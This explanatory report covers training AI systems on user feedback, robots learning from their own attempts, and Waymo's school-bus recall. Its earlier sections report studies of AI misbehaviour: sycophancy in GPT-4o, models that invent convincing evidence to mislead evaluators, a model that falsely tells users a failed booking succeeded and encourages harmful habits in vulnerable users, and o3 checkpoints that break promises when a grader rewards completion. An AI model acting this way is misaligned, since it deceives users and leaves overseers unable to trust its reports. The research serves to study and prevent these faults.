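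An invented example shows how an extra reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores higher, by 1.12 to 1.07. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.25 to 1.20. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

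Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's release process didn't test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

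| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm |
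| Monday 28 April | Began a rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI made a first correction about three days after the release began, by changing the instructions, and a full one about five days after, by rolling the release back. Finding out that something was wrong took most of the first three days. Changing the instructions took hours at most, and the rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

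The A/B test missed the problem because it also measured approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on such a test, and a larger or longer test would only have made the good result more certain. The test conversations probably contained plenty of flattery, but OpenAI had no measure that counted it as a fault. Flattery is also easy to miss in a single reply because it can look like kindness.

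### How a small preference for agreement grows

Raters prefer agreeable answers less strongly than the GPT-4o case might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

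Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. But when the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement. The cause of this difference is unclear, because the two collections used different questions and instructions as well as different raters.

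*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can enlarge a small bias. In the paper's idealised model of training, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(strength × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a system agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 points more than correcting the user. With the same rater bias, training at strength 1 raises the rate of agreement to 29%, and training at strength 4 raises it to 65%.

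Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they selected the highest-reward answer from many, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Training can therefore make a model worse on many questions even when the preference averaged over all questions is small.

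They also suspect, but have not tested, that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds a misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a riskier reward than independent raters' judgements, because they always come from the person who asked the question.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

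### Wrong answers that look right

Readers can spot flattery if they look for it, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a fault that careful readers miss. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, then had people judge the models' responses to 250 questions of each kind. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

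For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. After training, people approved of more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
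|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but could pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

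As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models that were rewarded for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

A model that can tell users apart may treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, who rated the latest version of the model in each round.

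In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users rated this well because, like Kongsilp's customers who thanked an agent for failed requests, they did not know about the failure. In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave better ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

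Averages hardly show this kind of harm. If a model gets worse for 2% of users but those users rate it higher, the change will look like an improvement in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users and decided what they would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. At first, they also described the vulnerable users as gullible, either directly or by implication, but the result held without that hint.

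Both 2024 studies used models that are now old and small, so their figures are not estimates for current systems. The later work on sycophancy makes the basic mechanism more credible, but shows that its strength varies a lot with the raters and the questions.

### Models that follow the grader

Researchers have more recently studied whether a model learns what its grader wants and pursues that directly. A model that does this can look well behaved as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing.

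In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.

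| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless conflicts over coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders more often. This trend was strong in some sets and weak or unclear in others. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

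These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader was also an automatic code checker, not a user. The finding still matters for any improvement loop, because a model that does what the grader rewards may pass a test and behave differently when it treats a task as ungraded. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. For example, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

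### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct remedy is to ask people for feedback after they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues tested a quicker version in their simulated shop. Before the customer rated the chatbot, another model simulated the purchase and showed whether the product met the customer's needs. Satisfaction still rose with training, but this time the purchase score also rose and ended above zero. In a study with real participants, the chatbot trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings.

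Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for a real delivery, which could add days or weeks to the feedback loop. The simulations can be somewhat inaccurate and still help, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false promises. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to simulate how a person's life will go after divorce advice. For advice like that, a company may have to wait for real outcomes or rely on expert judgement.

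### Combining rewards

A company can also balance approval against other rewards, which Meta's experiment supports up to a point. With a low weight on hearts, the chatbot lost only 4% of its helpfulness score and did not repeat its goodbyes. Han and colleagues found this balance by training several versions with different weights, and each round of training took one to two days on 256 processors. OpenAI was already combining several rewards in the GPT-4o case, which shows why a company has to repeat such tests whenever it adds one. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is also helpful, but they have not tried it.

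Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the model when it agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops the increase with the least possible change to the rest of training. They did not train a model with the penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A model could learn to evade that detection.

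An AI judge is not necessarily neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement ended about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down.

Before training, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This stopped the model from lying in the booking task, but it began to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in general safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to protect vulnerable users, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

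### Tests that can stop a release

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions can now count against a release even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

These rules address the decision that went wrong in April 2025, but the evidence that they work is indirect. A test can block only what it measures, and the standard tests missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. Williams and colleagues recommend checking the model in the kinds of situations it was trained in. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest also including tasks with known answers, because human testers can find a wrong answer convincing too.

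### What real users catch

Engineers who train on live use reasonably reply that real users object to cheating that a simulation would reward. Jackson and colleagues treat each of Composer's attempts at reward hacking as a bug report that helps them improve the reward. They add that if a reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

The GPT-4o case partly supports them, since three days of real use revealed what OpenAI's automatic tests and A/B test had missed. But it also shows how much depends on that "if", because the thumbs reward came from real users. Live use is slow to expose a false claim that pleases people, such as the one about the 8K television. The loop may train on the customer's good rating long before the television arrives.

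## Correcting robots and learning from their attempts

A person can usually tell within seconds whether a robot's attempt succeeded, because failures such as dropping a cup are easy to see. A shopper, by contrast, may not find out for days that a television lacks 8K resolution. Finding the cause of a robot's failure is harder, because the mistake may have happened minutes earlier. Each failure also takes time, may break something, and leaves a mess that somebody has to clear up before the robot can try again.

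The robots in this section run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and produce movements of the arms and grippers. Engineers usually start by training such a model to imitate demonstrations, which people record by steering the robot's arms remotely.

### Why small errors compound

A skilled operator rarely makes mistakes, so demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from them. If the robot reaches slightly too far to the left, its cameras show a scene that differs a little from its training data. Its next movement is then less reliable and may take it even further from the situations it was trained on.

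Suppose a task has T steps, and in familiar situations the robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, this is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. The number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length.

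In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot gets into, and the model trains on both the new and old examples. Repeating this teaches the robot how to get back on course. If it can recover from any mistake within k steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most εTk. With k = 5 and the same error rate, the limit is 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 1 in a task of 200. Errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) credit this improvement to this kind of interactive training.

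The calculation assumes that the expert can give the right action in any situation, however odd, and that the model becomes about as reliable in those situations as in the demonstrated ones. It also assumes that mistakes can be repaired, so it doesn't cover failures such as a smashed cup. The growth with the square of the length is a worst case, since a robot sometimes recovers from a small error without special training.

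People also find it hard to specify the right joint angles for a robot that is already moving. A later version, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets a person watch the robot, take over the controls when it seems necessary, and hand them back. The model then trains on what the person did. This is much more practical, but the robot learns nothing from situations in which the person chooses not to step in.

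### When people step in, and how well they correct

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied these decisions by asking eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They recorded about 200,000 steps, including about 40,000 under human control. For comparison, they trained a separate model to estimate how promising each situation was.

The robot's individual actions were about as good just before people took over as at other times. The difference was in its recent progress, which Teegavarapu and colleagues measured as

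progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago),

where V is the estimated promise of a situation. People tended to step in after this had levelled off or turned negative. In other words, they reacted to a robot that had been stuck for a while, not to a single bad movement. Engineers who treat the last action before a takeover as the mistake would therefore often blame the wrong one.

The corrections were also worse than demonstrations, and they did not reliably leave the robot in a better position to succeed. Some people used a different approach from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either approach can work, but a model that imitates both may mix them.

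Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints. Their method gives a small bonus to actions that a person took, to encourage the robot to explore in that direction, and the bonus fades as people intervene less. They leave the bonus out of the estimates for earlier situations, because otherwise training would also reward whatever made the person step in, and the robot could learn to get stuck to earn the bonus. The method achieved 10–50% higher success than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

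Eight people supervising a simulated robot is a small sample, and professional operators may react faster and make better corrections. The result is still a reason for caution about DAgger, which assumes that the expert is right.

### Tracing a failed espresso to the grasp

To make a double espresso with a commercial machine, a robot has to pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), grind beans into it, press the grounds flat, lock it into the machine, place the cup, run the shot and serve. If the robot grips the handle at a slight angle, the grinding and pressing may still go well, and the problem appears only when the portafilter won't slide into the machine. A person who takes over at that point corrects the insertion, although the mistake was the grasp.

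An outcome label is even less specific. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so the label "failed" on a 200-second attempt applies to all 10,000 commands. Cursor faces the same credit assignment problem with long coding tasks.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes Recap, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Recap trains a *value function*, a second model that predicts from the camera images how the rest of an attempt will go. Each step subtracts one point from an attempt's score, success ends the scoring, and failure subtracts a large penalty. A value of −4,000 therefore means roughly that the robot is either 4,000 steps from finishing, or closer but at some risk of failing.

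Recap then compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps (one second) later. The result is called the *advantage*:

A = (reward over the 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the value is −4,000 just before the grasp. After a good grasp it rises to −3,900, so the advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50. After a crooked grasp it falls to −6,000, because attempts that looked like this often failed later, so the advantage is −50 − 6,000 + 4,000 = −2,050. The second in which the robot made the mistake gets the low advantage, although nobody marked that second as bad. This can work only if the value function has learned from enough crooked grasps and the cameras show the difference.

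The main model trains on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label marking each action as high or low advantage. In most tasks, about 40% of the actions from the robot's own attempts are labeled "positive", meaning high advantage. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label to prompt the model for the better kind of action. Cursor's policy gradient would need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for the kind of model that produces these smooth movements. In a comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, a policy-gradient method trained on the same data did much worse than Recap.

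Recap labels every human correction as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but participants in the Q-OIL study did not. The problem may be smaller for Recap because its operators were experts. Still, Amin and colleagues found that interrupting a moving robot is disruptive and that corrections vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve finer things such as speed.

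### Two rounds of practice

Before practising a task, the Recap model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and from further demonstrations of that task. Then, in each of one or more rounds, the robots made a batch of attempts, people labelled the outcomes, and the team retrained both models from their original checkpoints on all the data so far.

Training on espresso used one round of 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. Amin and colleagues do not report how many hours this took. If each attempt lasted the full 200 seconds that the tests allow, collection would have taken about 47 robot-hours, plus cleanup time. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round across three robots, or up to 53 hours per robot each round at the ten-minute limit.

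The main measure was successful tasks per hour, which reflects both reliability and speed. Compared with the same model before it practised, Recap more than doubled this rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates reached about 90% or higher on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly became slower after the first round of practice and then reached twice its original output after the second, so a team that stopped after one round would have concluded that practice did not help.

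Practice without corrections also worked on an easier task. Four robots folded T-shirts and shorts 300 times in each of two rounds, and their output rose by 50%.

In another test, Amin and colleagues tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this needed no corrections, but the appendix lists more than 650 corrected attempts for the same experiment. The test is good evidence that a team can remove a known fault in about a thousand attempts, but weaker evidence that the robot can do so without corrections.

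### Sixteen robots that update while they work

Recap's robots get a new version of their model only after the team has collected a whole batch of data and retrained. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens that wait. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one model and practised eight tasks at the same time. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a shelf or a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each.

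Each robot sent its finished attempts to a central computer, which trained the model continuously and sent every robot a new version after every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, an attempt typically became available for training 41 seconds after it ended, and a new version took 38 seconds to reach a robot. This is far quicker than Cursor's updates, which take hours. But the published procedure sends each update to the robots without the automatic tests that a Composer checkpoint has to pass. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly account for safety.

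The only reward is 1 for success at the end, so the system has to work backwards to identify which actions helped. It values each second of movement by the situation it led to. If a robot fills the teapot well and then spills the tea, the filling can still receive credit because other attempts succeeded from a similar point. Plain imitation cannot learn from the failed attempt in this way.

The system also records the spread of values in each situation, not just the average. Suppose eight recorded actions have a value of 0.2 and two have a value of 0.9. The average of 0.34 hides the two good actions, so the system instead uses a figure near the top of the range, or a more cautious figure when the spread is wide. It scored 0.91 on the four long tasks, compared with 0.78 for a version that stored a single number.

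The live training lasted four hours and supplied about 60 robot-hours of data, less than a tenth of the total. It built on 652.5 hours of earlier data, including 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored failures.

| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Recap, adapted to eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
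| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, earlier data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four live hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The average of 0.95 combines success rates with partial credit. Each attempt at a grocery task either succeeded or failed, but on the long tasks evaluators scored every step, giving half a point for a step that needed a second try or had a small flaw. A robot that fails one of eight steps still scores 0.875, even if that failure means the customer gets no tea. Wang and colleagues do not say how many attempts each score is based on, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

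The comparison with other methods is not entirely like for like, because Wang and colleagues ran their own version of Recap, which practised for two rounds of about 60 robot-hours but did not use the recordings of deliberate failures. The last two rows are a better guide to what the live hours added. On the long tasks, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. HG-DAgger, which learned from corrections and successful attempts, improved scores on the long tasks only slightly on average and did worse at brewing tea than training on demonstrations alone.

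### Practice without further corrections

Someone has to watch a robot closely to correct it, so a larger fleet needs more operators. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped collecting corrections once their robots were moderately reliable. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, which the team calls Collective Experience Learning. Up to 96 robots practised the same task and shared one model.

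The method trains the model to imitate only successful attempts, and uses failures to choose which parts of those successes to train on more often. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It finds the ten most similar stretches in the successful attempts, adds a second before and after each, and trains the model on them more often. For example, if a lid topples as the robot tries to close a box, the model gets extra training on similar moments from attempts in which the lid went on.

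Yu and colleagues tested the method's parts with 16 robots on a long task, packing a phone with its case, manual, cable and charger. The model began at 79.2% success and reached 86.7% with the full method. It fell below its starting rate, to 64.2%, when it imitated all successes equally, and to 57.5% without the extra second on either side. The moments around a failure matter, but a window of a few seconds cannot include a cause from minutes earlier. After a failed attempt to make espresso, this search would find good insertions, and the model would learn about good grasps only from its general practice on successful attempts.

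More frequent updates did not help either. Sending out a new version every 100 training steps gave 75.0%, compared with the 86.7% from updating every 500 steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that very short intervals leave too little experience with each version.

For the main results, they tested each model 120 times on two robots that had not taken part in training.

| Task | Robots in last stage | After demonstrations | After corrections | After own attempts | People using remote control |
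|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in and unplugging a phone charger | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The rise from 79.2% to 98.3% for phone packing is too large to be due to chance, though with two failures in 120 trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. The last column shows the results when six people steered the same robots by remote control. Their success rates on phone packing ranged from 25% to 95%, so the robot beat the best operator by only about three points. A person packing phones by hand would presumably do better than any of these operators.

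Human corrections produced most of the improvement before this last stage. They raised phone packing from 1.7% to 79.2%, and the average across the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. In the 978 successful phone-packing attempts from the correction stage, operators were in control for 58% of the recorded frames. Yu and colleagues removed the need for further corrections, which is useful for a growing fleet, but they have not shown that robots can do without corrections from the start.

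Corrections could also do harm. Training on corrections from one robot lowered the success rate for assembling a stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, while training on corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. Yu and colleagues think the first model may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They also discard the first moments after each takeover before training, because people tend to hesitate or move abruptly then. Both problems fit Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings on the quality of corrections.

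The last stage took seven to eight hours per task. In the 96-robot run, this came to about 660 robot-hours and 9,834 attempts, or almost four weeks of nonstop work for a single robot. The amount of data mattered a great deal. With eight robots and the same hours per robot, phone packing got worse, falling from 79.2% to 70.8%.

It also makes the comparison with other methods hard to interpret. Recap reached 75.0% on phone packing in this study after only one round of practice with 458 new attempts. Another method, which trained on a single robot, reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts. Neither result shows how those methods would do with 9,834 attempts.

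### Labels and resets

All three systems reduce the need for people to demonstrate or correct movements, but none removes people from the loop.

| Human work | Recap | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations before practice | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Corrections during practice | Used on most tasks | Used when a robot needs help | None in the last stage |
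| Success or failure labels | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Resetting the scene | Needed | Not discussed | Needed |

Labelling an attempt takes much less skill than correcting it, but the label still needs a clear standard. Recap's raters judged several aspects of each attempt, and the team combined those judgments into one verdict. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an attempt counted as a failure if the robot moved a flower vase by more than 2 cm or, on most tasks, stood idle for more than eight seconds.

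A *reset* means putting the scene back as it was, for example by unpacking the phone and returning the manual, cable and charger to their racks. Software can repeat a simulated coding task any number of times, but every physical attempt has to wait for a reset. The 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators had to supply about 24 labels and as many resets each minute. Yu and colleagues do not say how many people this took.

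Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were moving and 31 were standing still. At 24 attempts a minute, that is about 1.3 minutes of waiting per attempt, compared with a typical 3.2 minutes of work. Breakdowns caused little of this waiting. A robot somewhere in the fleet failed every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time. Most of the waiting was probably for resets, so faster training would not have given these robots many more attempts.

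The robots would have spent much more time waiting if they had all worked in step. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records as if every robot had to finish an attempt before the next update, and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as much data. One slow reset would have held up all 96 robots. Letting each robot continue at its own pace avoids this, although some attempts then come from slightly older versions of the model.

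Amin and colleagues suggest that robots could eventually do some of this work, for example by using a higher-level model to plan how to reset the scene. A robot that can pack a phone might learn to unpack it. But it could then fail at either task, and a person would still have to step in when the reset went wrong. Automatic labels would carry the same risk of misreading as the judge in Kongsilp's simulated shop.

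### New robots, new objects and new places

Nearly all of these figures come from tasks the robots had practised. They show that practice makes a robot more reliable at a known job, which is valuable in a factory or a café. They are much weaker evidence of how the same robot would perform in another building.

Yu and colleagues tested the improvements on two robots that had supplied no training data. The improvements carried over, even though robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear. But the tasks and the three T-shirt colours were the same as in training, and the study did not measure performance with other kinds of clothing or at other sites.

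Wang and colleagues varied their test conditions more. In the grocery tests, they changed the products, clutter, shelf layouts, instruction wording and store arrangement. In the four long tasks, they mainly changed the positions of the objects and tools. However, all eight tasks were part of the training, and the study does not report separate scores for familiar and new arrangements.

Amin and colleagues come closest to a test in a new place. They ran a robot in an unfamiliar home, where it folded items it had not seen before for more than two hours without interruption. Their box-folding robots worked in a real factory but had also practised there, so that result applies to the site where the data came from. Another robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These runs show that the robots can keep going, but Amin and colleagues give no success rate for the new home and no comparison with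 the model before it practised. A robot in a new home may therefore make errors again that practice had removed elsewhere. Correcting them would take new attempts, with someone there to label each one and put the laundry back in the basket.

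## Finding and fixing errors in driverless cars

The robots in the previous section practised with people nearby who labelled each attempt and reset the scene, but a driverless taxi works among strangers, often with nobody inside. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and its fleet drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody can watch that much driving, so the company needs other ways to notice a car's mistakes.

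### How an operator learns of an error

Each car logs what its sensors picked up and what its software decided. Automatic checks can search these logs for hard braking or a broken traffic rule, but they depend on what the software recognised. If it never recognised a stop sign, a search for cars that ignored stop signs will miss the event.

Crashes are the easiest errors to notice. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The agency opened an inquiry five days later, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

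If a driverless car makes an illegal manoeuvre without crashing, there is no crash report, and if the car is empty, there is no passenger to complain. The operator may then learn of the error only from a police citation, a bystander or someone else's camera. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to count complaints, field reports, crash reports, legal claims and citations separately, and to explain how it first learned of each incident. Those explanations would show which errors Waymo finds itself and which it hears about from others.

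The car can also stop and ask a remote worker for help. These requests give engineers a list of situations that the software has trouble with. The list leaves out mistakes the software makes confidently, and Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with GPT-5-mini.

### Atlanta, September 2025

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) is extended, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to the children. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the local television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around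 a school bus that month.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, citing a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's own monitoring had also found a case. Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. The filing doesn't name the city, so it's unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses and traced it to a software release of 20 August, which had reached most of the fleet by mid-September.

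The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. An older feature made the car move out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After the release, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

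ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying the car had approached from an angle where it could not detect the flashing lights or the stop sign. Failing to detect the signals is a different fault from detecting them and moving anyway, and a fix for one may not fix the other.

### From a recording to a software change

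NHTSA's information request suggests how much an operator can reconstruct from a car's records. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it, along with a synchronised view of the car's planned path, its speed and its predictions for other road users. With such a record, an engineer can look for the moment when a stopped car's software classified the car as an obstruction.

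Engineers usually then turn the event into a test by loading the recorded scene into a simulator and letting the changed software drive. The car passes if it stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm. The software might pass this test and still fail on another street, so engineers also vary the distance, the direction of approach and the surrounding traffic.

Road users in a recording can't react when new software makes the car behave differently. In the original event, the Waymo car drove on, and the driver behind it may have followed. If the new software keeps the car where it is, the recorded driver will go straight through it. The simulator therefore needs artificial road users that react to the car, and the quality of the result depends on how realistically they behave.

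The tests also have to include cases where the car should move. A car that never made way for anyone would pass every school-bus test but block a city bus. Waymo made a narrow change so that its software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The filing mentions a "successful validation" of the change but gives no details of the tests.

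On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. The dates in the filing show how long each stage took.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to the decision to release a fix | 22 September – 30 October | 38 |
| Decision to the first updated cars | 30 October – 5 November | 6 |
| First updated cars to the whole fleet | 5 – 17 November | 12 |

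The whole process took eight weeks. More than two thirds of that time was spent noticing the pattern, finding its cause and writing the change. The rollout took twelve days because Waymo updated the cars in stages.

A *recall* here is a legal filing about a safety defect, and no car had to go to a garage. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had developed a fix and planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the new software more than three weeks before the filing. Waymo owns every car, so it did not have to find owners or wait for them to install anything.

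### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, was unusually well placed to check the fix. In 2024 it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the letter quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

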